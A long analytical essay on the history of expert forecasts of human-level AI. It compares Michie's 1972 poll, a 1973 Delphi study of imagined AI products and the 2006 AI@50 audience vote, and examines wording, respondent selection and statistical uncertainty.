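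People in a field may overestimate how soon it will succeed, because their grants and careers depend on the expectation of results, and people who think a goal impossible seldom spend their lives on it. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* finds that some of the first AI researchers, though not all, seem to have thought a couple of decades might be enough. Some of them believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought. The review also cites a 1988 claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If Moravec was right, McCarthy had become far more cautious by the time he wrote to Michie.

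By 1972 researchers also had reasons to give a long forecast. Many had worked on programs that disappointed them, and they knew better than outsiders how hard it was to get a machine to cross a room. Nobody could hold them to a date fifty years away. A distant date also made the social dangers less urgent, which suited anyone who wanted to avoid restrictions on research. Someone seeking money in 1972 would have done best to promise industrial results soon and human-level machines much later. An honest expert could have held the same view, because assembling a water pump is easier than equalling an adult. So even a large gap between the two curves in Michie's figure would not show whether self-interest had influenced the answers.

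The respondents' interests are easier to identify in the question about takeover. Their field depended on public money, so "negligible" was the safe answer, but only about half of those who replied gave it. The others said that their own work carried a substantial or overwhelming risk, and statements against the speaker's interest usually deserve some extra weight. The extra weight should be modest here, because a machine would have to be very capable to take over anything, so calling the danger serious also flatters the field. Respondents may also have spoken more freely if they thought that only Michie would see their forms.

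## What else were AI researchers asked between 1973 and 2005?

Six months after Michie's article appeared, AI researchers met at Stanford for their third international joint conference, which began on 19 August (IJCAI, 1973). In *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence*, Kling (1973) welcomed the conference's three sessions on the funding, applications and impact of AI as a "timely burst of attention". He also mentioned the Delphi study by Firschein and colleagues.

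Firschein and colleagues thought that machines were "still remote" from anything as complex as human thought, and they did not ask their experts when that would change. The only dates their paper gives for machines reaching adult human level seem to be those it reprints from Michie's poll. Because they thought that computer applications were already gaining influence over human affairs, they thought up products that AI research might lead to and asked when each would have a prototype and when it would go on sale. They also asked whether various uses and consequences of the products were possible, and whether they were desirable.

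### Twenty-one imaginary products

Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto. Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum worked at the Stanford Research Institute, where Coles wrote problem-solving programs for a robot. The four described their work to engineers in *Intelligent machines are on the way* (IEEE Spectrum, 1974). This work was almost certainly the study reported in the 1973 paper, since the article refers readers to a later paper with the same title.

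They first presented a list of 21 products at a workshop held by the San Francisco chapter of an engineering society, which Firschein had once chaired. The participants had to imagine they were consultants to "International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc.", a company that had spent heavily to hire some of the best people in the field and now had to choose what to make. They were to consider whether each product was feasible, how to sell it and how it would affect society. The scenario may have encouraged optimism, because the company had already hired its researchers and wanted to know which product to start with.

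The workshop judged thirteen of the products feasible and likely to be available within fifteen years, or by about 1989. IEEE Spectrum illustrates nine of these and names the other four, including a "machine-animal symbiont" that would use an animal's eyes and brain to extend what a machine could do. The magazine omits the remaining eight products, which the workshop presumably doubted. If so, readers saw only the forecasts the workshop was optimistic about.

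Forty-one AI experts, including members of the council that linked the international conferences, took part in the Delphi study at about the same time. IEEE Spectrum gives no other names, no response rate and no breakdown by country or employer, so about as little is known about this panel as about Michie's 67. The table shows the nine illustrated products and what machines could already do.

| Product | What machines could do by 1974 | Panel's date for a prototype |
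|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification of people | Tell apart 50 to 100 faces, voices or fingerprints | Late 1970s |
| Order taker that answers by voice | Handle about 500 items | About 1980 |
| Automatic diagnostician | Suggest a diagnosis from symptoms and test results, without observing the patient | About 1980 |
| Industrial robot that sees what it handles | Repeat fixed tasks such as spot welding | About 1980 |
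| Universal game player | Play several games, each with its own program | By 1980 |
| Robot tutor | Answer a student's unexpected questions | Early 1980s |
| Automated intelligence system | Look for links between facts that people had prepared | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | Transcribe 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time | Mid-1980s |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Regulate a heartbeat with a pacemaker | Mid-1980s |

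All nine dates fall within about a dozen years. The magazine gives only prototype dates, although the study also covered commercial ones. It does not report whether the dates are medians or how far the experts disagreed, so "about 1980" could summarise forty similar answers or a range from 1975 to 2000.

The panel expected the robot tutor, which was to accept "verbal" responses from a student and teach almost as well as a person, before the talking typewriter. This order is puzzling if "verbal" means spoken, because the tutor would then have needed much of the typewriter's ability. Perhaps the experts imagined a tutor that understood a few hundred words about one subject, or dated each product separately without asking what it depended on.

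### How the rounds worked

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey had devised the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The experts in this study answered three rounds of questionnaires anonymously. After each round the organisers sent them a summary of the answers, and the experts could then revise or add to their earlier answers. Anonymity was meant to let people write what they thought without embarrassment, and a junior researcher could disagree with a famous one without knowing it.

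In a Delphi survey, the answers usually move closer together from one round to the next, which makes them look more certain than they are. Suppose five experts predict that a machine will arrive in 1976, 1978, 1980, 1990 and 2010. The median is 1980 and the answers span 34 years. After seeing a summary of the answers, the last two experts change theirs to 1985 and 1995. The median is still 1980 but the span is now 19 years, although nobody has learned anything new about the machine. The two may have had good reasons to change their minds, or they may just have disliked being far from the others. The answers of a 41-person Delphi panel are therefore not independent, whereas Michie's respondents, as far as anyone knows, did not see each other's answers.

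The four organisers acknowledged that all three rounds together took an expert about five hours, which few could spare. They also reported that some experts objected to part or all of the method but did not think it worth the effort to revise the questionnaire, so they answered half-heartedly. IEEE Spectrum does not report how many did so. These experts could easily finish the second and third rounds by agreeing with the group, so some of the convergence may have come from boredom.

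Giving more weight to the best-informed answers was also difficult. The experts rated their own expertise, and the organisers suspected that true experts were modest while novices overrated themselves. Most ratings clustered around "moderately expert". Suppose an expert answers 1990 and a novice answers 1980. If they accurately rate themselves 5 and 1, the weighted average is about 1988. If both choose 3, their answers count equally and the average is 1985.

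The organisers tried to "calibrate" the answers with a technique from Andrew Lipinski of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. They did not explain the technique in the magazine or report how much it changed the dates. They doubted there was any valid way around the problem. Since they did not know who the true experts were, they had no independent standard to calibrate against. The usual solution is to compare someone's past forecasts with what happened, but that takes years, and most of these experts had probably never made a forecast that anyone could check.

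They took more care with the wording than Michie seems to have done. They tested a draft on experts at the Stanford Research Institute and on Delphi method specialists at two other organisations, then changed several questions and some of the products. During the study, they redefined some products because the first descriptions were too vague.

### What the panel thought the products would do to people

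Some of the panel's opinions on consequences survive in the magazine's captions, which seem to follow a scale of likelihood. It was "very possible" that the talking typewriter would displace secretaries or change their work, and a "more doubtful possibility" that artificial organs would significantly extend human life. Game-playing machines seemed unlikely to draw people away from television. The captions do not give the numbers behind these phrases.

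The four use Michie's word "takeover" for something much more ordinary, a "machine takeover of human tasks". They list its possible effects as lost jobs, decisions concentrated in fewer hands, and complete dependence on machines for work such as weather prediction and economic forecasting. This is close to Michie's worry about cities that rely on networks nobody understands, although his question about a takeover of "human affairs" suggests more than lost jobs.

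Their remedy was more specific than anything in Green's outline from Lake Como. They suggested a review board, like those for safety and ethics in medicine, with members from AI, law and politics. It could recommend legislation and issue safety guidelines for robots working around people. They had a practical reason, since some mobile robots already in laboratories were fast and strong enough to injure someone.

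The organisers also contacted critics of AI, one of whom compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and thinks he has solved part of the problem of reaching the moon. IEEE Spectrum does not say whether any critics were among the 41. If none were, their opinions affected the article's tone but not the dates it reported.

### Why a product is easier to date than adult human level

The talking typewriter had to type ordinary speech as fast as people talk, with no more mistakes than a human typist. Two judges could test a machine against this standard and agree on the result. They could also see how much progress was still needed, because existing machines could handle 50 to 100 separate words. Michie's undefined milestone had neither a test nor an agreed starting point.

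Product questions also let sceptics take part. Someone who believed that no machine would ever think had no good answer on Michie's form, but could still estimate when a computer would take orders by telephone.

However, the distinction does not hold for some of the products. The universal game player had to learn a new game when taught "as one would teach a human opponent", which tests general learning as much as skill at chess or Scrabble. The article explains that this was hard because people find a useful way to look at a problem before they solve it, and nobody knew how to get a computer to do that. Speech was hard for a related reason. Listeners need to know the language, and often the meaning, to hear separate words in a continuous sound, so even the typewriter might have needed some understanding of what people were talking about. A program also had to work out what "it" meant in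 a sentence about a car, a toy and a driveway, the same difficulty Michie had illustrated with the councilmen and the women.

The panel therefore expected that several machines would exist within about ten years, though they depended on solving problems the organisers called unsolved. Only one of the 63 people who answered Michie's question expected adult human level within ten years. The two results are compatible if a good tutor or game player does not need most of an adult's knowledge. If it does, the Delphi panel was far more optimistic than Michie's respondents, and perhaps did not notice because nobody asked them about general ability.

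A much later survey asked about both specific achievements and human-level machine intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compares the 2019 answers of researchers who had published at two leading conferences with those from a similar survey in 2016. In 2016 the researchers gave an even chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 that date was 2034. The date for human-level machine intelligence hardly changed, going from 2058 to 2060, although the later definition was easier to satisfy. It required machines to outperform typical workers at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks, while the earlier one required every task. Respondents evidently did not base their forecasts for human-level intelligence on their forecasts for specific achievements.

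Zhang and colleagues also found that the form of a question affects the answer. Respondents who estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability of success gave timelines 57 per cent shorter than those who estimated the probability of success within a given number of years. Michie's form offered a short list of delays, and the Delphi questionnaire asked for dates. Neither asked about probabilities, but part of any difference between their results could still come from the format.

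The later survey gives details about its respondents that the earlier ones lack. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 people, received 524 responses and could use 296 of them for the forecasts. They found that respondents had somewhat less-cited work than non-respondents and were more likely to be in universities. Nobody can make this comparison for the 41 experts of 1973.

### What became of the forecasts

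The panel's forecast for medical diagnosis was for a system that took data directly from the patient. The magazine had already counted programs that worked from reported symptoms as existing technology. Kulikowski (2015), in *An Opening Chapter of the First Generation of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, reports that researchers had developed several prototype medical programs and tested them clinically by 1975, five years before the panel's date. These programs held structured medical knowledge, such as rules and the causes of diseases. Most of them probably worked from reported symptoms, so they do not show that the forecast was right.

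The industrial robot raises the same difficulty. Before anyone made the forecast, General Motors had demonstrated a system that used vision to line up a car's wheel with the studs on its hub, which could count as a prototype. But specialists in the mid-1980s still expected to wait some time for good general eye–hand coordination.

The robot tutor forecast can be checked more directly, against an opinion given close to its due date. In August 1983 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria, called a meeting on the future of AI. *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983) collected the contributions in advance. In it, Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex wrote that a flexible tutor would need a detailed representation of its subject and of how people reason about it, and a model of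 what each student knew. She considered this a task "for the long range rather than tomorrow". The Delphi article had included a similar warning, that success depended on progress in language and in the psychology of learning.

Boden was also cautious about programs like the automated intelligence system, which would have had to gather knowledge for itself. In 1983 programs could summarise most short news stories about particular topics such as earthquakes and hijackings, but only by fitting each story to an outline that a programmer had written. Boden expected researchers to work on programs that learned new outlines, but she did not expect a high degree of success within ten years. This was one expert's opinion, though it seems unlikely that a full prototype could have existed without her knowing of the advance.

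The organisers wrote that forecasters tend to overestimate what is possible soon and underestimate what is possible later, so missing the date by a few years would not have surprised them much. The results for the tutor and the automated intelligence system fit the first tendency. Michie's poll looked fifty years ahead, so it might show both.

### Thirty years without a date

After these two studies, the question about human-level AI seems to have disappeared from surveys. Zhang and colleagues count nineteen surveys on when human-level or general AI would arrive, beginning with Michie's in 1972. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Coefficient Giving's review of past forecasts, knew of none between that survey and one in 2005, the year before AI@50.

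He was counting only surveys that asked for a date. In the mid-1980s, for example, Massimo Negrotti surveyed how European AI researchers thought, but a survey of opinions can ask whether a machine could ever match a person without asking when. A later summary can easily confuse the two questions. Someone who answers "yes, in principle" may expect to wait ten years or a thousand, so a large majority for "possible" would be compatible with any answer on Michie's form.

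In the October 1973 newsletter that carried Kling's notes, SIGART (1973) printed a form for members to fill in, tear out and return. It asked whether they wanted national conferences, and what percentage of the sessions should be technical papers, tutorials, panel discussions or working sessions. Adding a question about machine intelligence at adult human level would have been an easy way to survey a larger group and compare the answers with Michie's result.

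The most likely reason nobody asked is that few researchers still treated the matter as urgent. Coefficient Giving concludes from several histories of the field that experts seldom discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they remembered how earlier predictions had failed. A search for published predictions by individuals found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three used the growth of computer power to work out when it would match an estimate of the brain's. The searchers came from a small circle interested in the subject, so they could have missed predictions elsewhere, but the shortage is at least consistent with the lack of polls.

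The boom in expert systems did not revive the question. Coefficient Giving calls the evidence mixed but thinks the excitement was mainly about narrow commercial programs. A 1982 article in *Fortune* began by comparing a computer with "genuine intelligence" to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it was about how hard it was to get small programs to work. Patrick Winston of MIT told the magazine that the field had exaggerated when money was short and that he feared another disappointment, so researchers who shared his worry had little to gain from predicting a year.

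In 1977 John McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. The following year he gave the same range for domestic robots. By 1981 Minsky was quoting him as having said four to 400. Coefficient Giving found no version of the remark earlier than 1977, but McCarthy's April 1972 letter to Michie already contains the figures five and 500. His estimate therefore did not change during the years when the field is supposed to have lost its confidence, though the range was so wide that hardly any news could have changed it.

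The contributors to the 1983 Austrian meeting did not vote on anything. Boden made some forecasts for the next ten years and listed learning, high-level vision and everyday knowledge of the physical world as "long-range" research, without dates. Two other contributors, Roger Schank and Stephen Slade, thought that an AI program might well win a Nobel prize in the following century. In their preface, Trappl and Vasko cited a recent survey of Nobel laureates, who expected computers, AI and robotics to have the most influence in the next century.

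## What did the AI@50 audience poll ask, and what does its result mean?

The organisers of AI@50 asked their audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Surveys of AI researchers had hardly ever asked for a date in the previous thirty years or so. The question was one of 39 multiple-choice questions that the audience answered over three days. Later writers usually report that 41 per cent of the voters thought it would take more than 50 years and another 41 per cent thought it would never happen.

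### The conference and its keypads

James Moor, a professor of philosophy at Dartmouth, directed the conference. The writer Brock Brower and Carey Heckman, an adjunct professor of philosophy, made up his steering committee. Two Dartmouth offices, two private foundations and DARPA paid for the event. DARPA gave $200,000, according to *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006) in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth.

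DARPA wanted a report in return. A 2007 copy of Wikipedia's *AI@50* article lists what the report was to cover, including whether AI's original problems had proved easier or harder than first thought, and what the participants believed would be the main research challenges of the next fifty years. The organisers may have asked the audience so many questions because polling would have been a quick way to collect such beliefs, but this is a guess.

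Turning Technologies of Youngstown, Ohio, supplied the audience response system, a set of wireless keypads called TurningPoint. In its printed programme, Dartmouth College (2006) thanks the company and describes the system as "used extensively" during the conference.

The programme lists 32 main speakers, including the five veterans of the 1956 workshop: McCarthy, Minsky, Trenchard More, Ray Solomonoff and Oliver Selfridge. The others included Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks, Peter Norvig of Google, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Sherry Turkle of MIT, who studied how people relate to computers. Eight more people presented submitted papers on the Saturday, several on philosophical subjects such as machine ethics and whether a person could survive death as a "digital ghost".

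### The question and the votes

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), a later survey of AI experts, gives the fullest account of the poll and compares the organisers' figures with its own. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had spoken at AI@50 and taken part in the voting, and his co-author Nick Bostrom obtained the unpublished results from Moor and Heckman. The paper lists three questions from the first day, Thursday 13 July, with the number of votes for each answer.

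Question 3 asked for "the earliest" date by which machines would manage to simulate both learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Its wording follows the conjecture of the 1956 workshop, which Dartmouth had printed on the programme without the original's "in principle". Question 6 asked when, at the earliest, people would understand the brain's architecture (how it organises and controls itself) well enough to simulate human thought by machine. Both questions had the same five options.

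| Answer | Question 3: machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | Question 6: people understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 (5%) | 12 (11%) |
| Between 11 and 25 years | 3 (2%) | 15 (14%) |
| Between 26 and 50 years | 14 (11%) | 24 (22%) |
| More than 50 years | 50 (41%) | 44 (40%) |
| Never | 50 (41%) | 15 (14%) |
| Total votes | 123 | 110 |

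Only 23 of the 123 people who voted on question 3 chose 50 years or less. That is 19 per cent, although subtracting the two rounded figures of 41 per cent from 100 gives 18. Six people chose "within 10 years" and three chose "between 11 and 25 years", which is odd because the most extreme option would normally attract few people. The difference could be chance, or a few voters may have thought that a loose simulation would count.

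If "never" counts as the latest possible answer, the median is the 62nd vote, which falls in the open-ended category "more than 50 years". The poll therefore shows only that the median is later than 2056. Leaving out everyone who said "never" puts the median of the remaining 73 votes in the same category. If 12 of the people who chose "more than 50 years" had instead chosen "never", the median would have been "never", whereas 39 of them would have had to choose an earlier answer to bring it down to 50 years or less.

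Question 5, which had its own set of options, asked when, if ever, people would understand the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", well enough to simulate thought. Five people thought we already did, 11 chose 10 years, 9 chose 25 and 19 chose 50. Another 26 chose "within the next 100 years or more", which has no upper limit despite the word "within", and 19 chose "never". In total, 44 of the 89 votes were for 50 years or less, one short of a majority.

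The number of voters fell from 123 on question 3 to 89 on question 5, then rose to 110 on question 6. At least 21 people voted on question 6 but not on question 5, so the drop was probably not just due to people leaving. Some may have found question 5 confusing or not pressed a key in time. Nobody seems to have recorded how many people in the room chose not to vote.

### How the results survived

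Until Müller and Bostrom published their figures, readers had to rely on a blog for information about the poll. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014), a short summary, cites the blog as its source and later noted that the pages had become inaccessible. It describes "a seemingly informal seven-question poll" and reports that the number of participants is unknown. It was last updated in December 2020, four years after the count of 123 participants was published.

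Meg Houston Maker, whose conference notes Wikipedia listed in 2007, probably wrote the blog. She summarised several sessions and wrote separate posts about the polling questions, from a "First Polling Question" to a sixth and then a "Final Polling Question". That makes seven, so the "seven-question poll" is probably a count of her posts. An editor thanked her on Wikipedia for the notes on 17 July 2006, two days after the conference ended, so she wrote at least some of them during the conference or just after it.

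AI Impacts gives the question as "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" The organisers' version has "machines" instead of "computers" and singles out learning, but these differences probably had little effect on the votes. It also includes the words "the earliest", which matter more. For example, a voter might think there is a small chance of success by 2040 and an even chance by 2080. If asked when it will happen, this voter would probably say 2080, which is "more than 50 years", but if asked for the earliest it could happen, they might say 2040, which is "between 26 and 50 years".

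The organisers' wording is more likely than AI Impacts' version to have appeared on the screen, since it came with the data and keeps the awkward grammar of a question with options attached. If the voters noticed the words "the earliest", the result was more pessimistic than AI Impacts' version suggests, because 100 people ruled out success within 50 years. But with a few seconds to press a key, they may have read "the earliest that machines will" as "when will machines".

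The percentages are more certain than the wording, because Maker's notes and the organisers' records reached later readers by different routes and both give 41 per cent for each of the two main answers. The counts in all three of Müller and Bostrom's tables also add up to the printed totals. Müller and Bostrom were less careful with Michie's poll, where they present 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 as percentages although these add up to 62. The figures are presumably counts of people that someone read off Michie's graph. Three of them differ by one from Stuart's counts, but the median is "50 years" in both versions.

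AI Impacts also mentions two partial descriptions of the poll, one in a 2011 paper by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel and the other in Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 article *When Will AI Be Created?* Both appeared before the organisers' data were in print, so they probably relied on Maker's notes. If so, they are not independent evidence for the percentages.

The other 36 questions may not be lost. Müller and Bostrom call the three they printed a selection from a larger set of results, so at least four people (Müller, Bostrom, Moor and Heckman) once had more. Nine of the missing questions come from the first day, when the audience also answered the question about human intelligence. Recordings of the talks are online and might show when the audience voted and what people had just heard.

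### Who could have been in the room?

According to AI Impacts, Muehlhauser's first caveat is that many of the voters were probably college students, not experts. The programme allows a rough check. It lists 44 scheduled speakers, including those who gave welcoming remarks, and DARPA funding also let the organisers invite 25 young post-doctoral researchers. Even if all 69 voted on question 3, other people cast 54 of the 123 votes.

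Some of the 54 could have been members of an advisory committee of Dartmouth academics and others. The two committees add at most 14 people who were not also speakers. So at least 40 of the voters were people the programme does not mention, except perhaps as part of the general welcome. The number was probably higher, because some of the Friday and Saturday speakers may not have arrived by Thursday.

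They may have included more young people funded by DARPA than the programme suggests, since Moor later put the number of graduate and post-doctoral students it sponsored at several dozen. Müller and Bostrom describe the audience as prominent AI researchers, DARPA-funded graduate students and "a few theoreticians". They do not mention undergraduates or members of the public, but their description is only one sentence long, and Müller may not have known who everyone was. The student newspaper reported on the conference, and an undergraduate helped Heckman make a library exhibition for it, so at least a few Dartmouth students knew about it and could have come.

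Muehlhauser was probably right that there were many students, but "college students" may mislead. The ones DARPA sponsored had chosen a career in research, and some of them may have known more about current methods than the founders did. Solomonoff, who was 80, told The Dartmouth that the most interesting part of the conference was hearing about the latest work from younger scientists. The newspaper reported that younger scientists and post-docs gave most of the presentations, which is hard to reconcile with a programme full of professors.

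It is fairly safe to conclude that most of the experts there did not expect success by 2056. The students' presence matters less for this half of the result than for the other, because only 23 of the 123 voters chose 50 years or less. Even if all 23 were experts, they would be a majority of the experts only if no more than 45 experts voted. If the speakers and the invited post-docs all count as experts, and all 69 voted, then at most a third of them expected success within 50 years.

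The 50 votes for "never" could all have come from the 54 or more voters who were neither speakers nor invited post-docs, or nearly all of them could have come from the experts. The totals do not favour either possibility, but some speakers' remarks suggest that the votes came from both groups. Trenchard More, who had been at the 1956 workshop and had a career at IBM behind him, thought machines very unlikely ever to match the human imagination, so "never" was probably the option closest to his view.

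It is unclear which way students would have pulled the vote. Students starting out in the field had reasons to hope for quick progress, but undergraduates who came out of curiosity might have found the idea of a thinking machine absurd. The organisers could have found out by first asking people to enter their status on the keypad. They may have done so, since Müller and Bostrom did not print some of the questions, including the first two from the first day.

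### Did "every other aspect" include consciousness?

Muehlhauser's second caveat is that voters may have thought the question was partly about whether a machine could be conscious. Someone might expect machines to do everything people can do but doubt that they would ever feel anything. If that person took "every aspect of human intelligence" to include inner experience, they would have to vote "never".

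The word "simulate" counts against this reading. A machine could simulate a conscious person without being conscious, just as a program can simulate a storm without making anything wet. A voter who took the word literally could have left consciousness out. But the 1956 conjecture also used the word, and many in the audience may have heard the question as a paraphrase of the field's original aim without thinking about the verb.

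Some of those involved thought of intelligence very broadly. Brower was interviewed for *It's a no-brainer* (Bradbury, 2006), a newspaper article about the anniversary. He called Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, an "idiot savant" because it could only play chess and "doesn't have a mental state". He added that at 75 he had begun to think of his emotions as part of his intelligence. Minsky's Thursday talk was titled "The Emotion Machine". Anyone who agreed with Brower would have had to include feelings in "every other aspect", and might have doubted that a machine could simulate them.

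Müller, however, distinguished intelligence from consciousness. His Saturday paper discussed Brooks's proposal to build robots without internal representations of the world, and in the published version he considered it promising for fully intelligent agents but not for conscious ones. A voter who made the same distinction could have given a date for intelligence while believing that no robot of that kind would be conscious.

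The votes on question 6 offer a better test, because it asks about simulating "human thought" rather than every aspect of intelligence. Fifty people said "never" to question 3, but only 15 said "never" to question 6. If everyone who voted on question 6 had also voted on question 3, then 13 of the earlier voters did not vote on question 6. Even if all 13 had said "never" to question 3, the other 37 who said "never" also voted on question 6, and at most 15 of them said "never" again. On that assumption, at least 22 people believed that we would one day understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought, but that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

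These two answers are easy to reconcile if intelligence includes more than thought, such as emotion or consciousness. They are harder to reconcile if the two mean the same thing, because somebody would presumably build the simulation once it was possible. But some of the 22 may have thought that the project would be too expensive or that governments would ban it. A few newcomers could also have joined for question 6, which would lower the minimum, and some people may have pressed keys without much thought. The difference still supports Muehlhauser's caveat, but it cannot show whether consciousness, emotion or something else caused it.

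People who were quite optimistic about machines could also have answered "never." Norvig suggested that searching the enormous amount of text on the web could help solve some of AI's traditional problems, though not in the way people solve them. Someone who agreed might have expected computers to overtake people at most tasks but seen no reason for anyone to reproduce every detail of human intelligence, including its forgetfulness and mistakes.

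Few people said "never" in Müller and Bostrom's own survey in 2012 and 2013, when the question was about work. They avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence", which they thought would provoke resistance, and defined their milestone as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability of such a machine, or ticked "never". Of 170 people, seven (4 per cent) ticked "never" for the 50 per cent level and 28 (16 per cent) for the 90 per cent level.

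The comparison exaggerates the effect of the wording, because 72 of the 170 respondents had attended conferences on AGI, whose attendees were committed to pursuing it. Progress between 2006 and 2012 may also have changed some minds. But even the higher of the two figures is well under half of the 41 per cent at Dartmouth. That figure also includes people who thought success more likely than not but would never be 90 per cent sure, a doubt that voters at AI@50 had no way to express.

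### What the speakers said

Kurzweil gave the most confident forecast of the conference in a talk called "Why We Can Be Confident of Turing Test Capability Within a Quarter Century". The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, requires a machine to convince a judge in conversation that it is human. Many people at the conference disagreed with Kurzweil. His talk did not affect the answers to question 3, because he spoke on Friday afternoon and the vote was on Thursday. Only nine people had chosen 25 years or less. Someone could have accepted his forecast without choosing that answer, since a machine might pass for a person in conversation without having every aspect of human intelligence.

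The five veterans of 1956 disagreed about the next half-century. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured, a more definite opinion than his old range of five to 500 years. Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off, and worried more about the political danger of putting so much power in the hands of individuals and governments. Selfridge expected computers to have feelings by 2056 but not to reach human level. Minsky gave no date but thought progress depended on a few bright researchers pursuing their own ideas. Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match people's imagination.

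Two of the five, McCarthy and Solomonoff, were more hopeful than about four-fifths of the audience. Five people are too few for the comparison to mean much, though the difference might reflect founders' attachment to their field. Selfridge expected machines to acquire feelings before general intelligence, whereas a voter who said "never" because of emotion would have expected the opposite.

Moor told the student newspaper that the field had done "some of the hard stuff early" while "some of the easy stuff" was almost impossible. He explained that you can tell a machine that something is a stairway, but it does not think about going up or down. Michie had described much the same difficulty in 1973. Solomonoff expected "a lot of progress in the next few years". Both remarks are compatible with a vote for "more than 50 years", since a field can advance quickly and still be decades from its goal.

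In Bradbury's article, McCarthy admits he had hoped the 1956 workshop would make "a substantial dent" in the problem of human-level AI. He says it did not, mainly because AI was much harder to develop than people had expected. The article also quotes four people from industry and universities who do not appear on the AI@50 programme, so their doubts are not evidence of what people at the conference thought. One of them, a software company executive, calls human-level AI a "fully conscious AI system", as if intelligence and consciousness came together. Some of the voters may have made the same assumption.

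McCarthy had a different test for human-level AI. He said we would know we had reached it when a machine could answer our questions about the consequences of various personal or national policies. A machine could do this without passing for a person or feeling anything, though Bradbury takes McCarthy's answer as a description of the Turing test. By that standard, McCarthy could have thought human-level AI likely by 2056 and still voted "never" on question 3.

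## Did opinion in the field change between 1972 and 2006?

At AI@50, 100 of the 123 voters (81 per cent) thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. In Michie's poll, only 26 of the 63 respondents (41 per cent) had said "more than 50 years". The field may have lost confidence between the polls, a period that included two AI winters, but the two percentages are weaker evidence of this than they look.

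### Could chance explain the difference?

A sample of 63 people seldom matches the whole field exactly, even if someone picks them by lottery. Statisticians describe this kind of error with a confidence interval, a range around the sample's result. If they drew many random samples and worked out a 95 per cent interval for each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true figure. The usual approximate formula is

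p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of the sample that gave the answer and n is the number of people in it. For Michie's poll, p is 26/63, or 0.413, and n is 63. Multiplying 0.413 by 0.587 gives 0.242, and dividing by 63 gives 0.00385. The square root is 0.062, and 1.96 times that is 0.122. The interval therefore runs from 29 to 53 per cent. Even with a perfect lottery, the true share could have been under a third or a small majority.

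This range is much wider than the disagreement over the count, which Müller and Bostrom read from Michie's graph as 40 per cent and Coefficient Giving puts at 42.

AI Impacts had the percentages from the AI@50 poll but not the number of voters, so its readers could not calculate an interval. The table shows how much the interval around the 41 per cent who chose "more than 50 years" depends on that number.

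| Number of voters | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 27% to 55% |
| 100 | 31% to 51% |
| 123 (the actual number, with 50 votes for this answer) | 32% to 49% |
| 200 | 34% to 48% |

The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, so four times as many voters only halve it. The interval for "more than 50 years" and "never" together is 74 to 88 per cent, far above Michie's. The gap between the two polls is 40 percentage points, with an interval of 26 to 54 points. If both groups had been random samples answering the same question, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

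### Why the real uncertainty is larger

Neither group was a random sample, and the formula does not account for that. Suppose that in 1972 60 per cent of the field expected a wait of more than 50 years, but that these doubters were half as likely as their colleagues to receive the form and return it. There would be 30 answers from doubters for every 40 from the others, so doubters would make up 43 per cent of the respondents, which is close to what Michie found. A hundred times as many answers would narrow the interval to between 42 and 44 per cent, which would still exclude the true figure of 60.

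The same unchanged field could also have produced the AI@50 result, but only if doubters were almost three times as likely as others to attend and vote. Some sceptical students or philosophers may have come out of curiosity. Still, the conference celebrated AI, and an imbalance that large, in the opposite direction from the one in 1972, is hard to believe. Selection effects could more easily explain part of the gap than all of it.

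Müller and Bostrom looked for this problem in their own survey of 2012 and 2013, which 170 of 549 people answered. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They then emailed 28 people who had not answered and pressed them to reply. Three did, and two of these expected human-level machines earlier than was typical of their group. That is mildly reassuring, but the other 25 may have been the ones who agreed with Dreyfus.

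The formula also treats the answers as independent. Many of Michie's respondents may have come from the same few laboratories and picked up one another's opinions. The voters at AI@50 sat in one hall and had probably just seen the totals for two earlier questions. If Michie's 63 answers contained only as much information as 25 independent ones, the interval would run from 22 to 61 per cent.

### Two different questions

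| | Michie's poll | AI@50 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Intelligence "at adult human level" | Learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence" | More doubt in 2006 |
| What to estimate | The number of years before it exists | The earliest that it will happen | Less doubt in 2006 |
| Longest answers | "50 years", "more than 50 years" | "Between 26 and 50 years", "more than 50 years", "never" | More doubt in 2006 |
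| Respondents | British and American computer scientists in or close to the field | AI researchers, philosophers, brain scientists, students and others | Unclear |
| Method | A form, probably completed alone | Keypads in a hall | Unclear |

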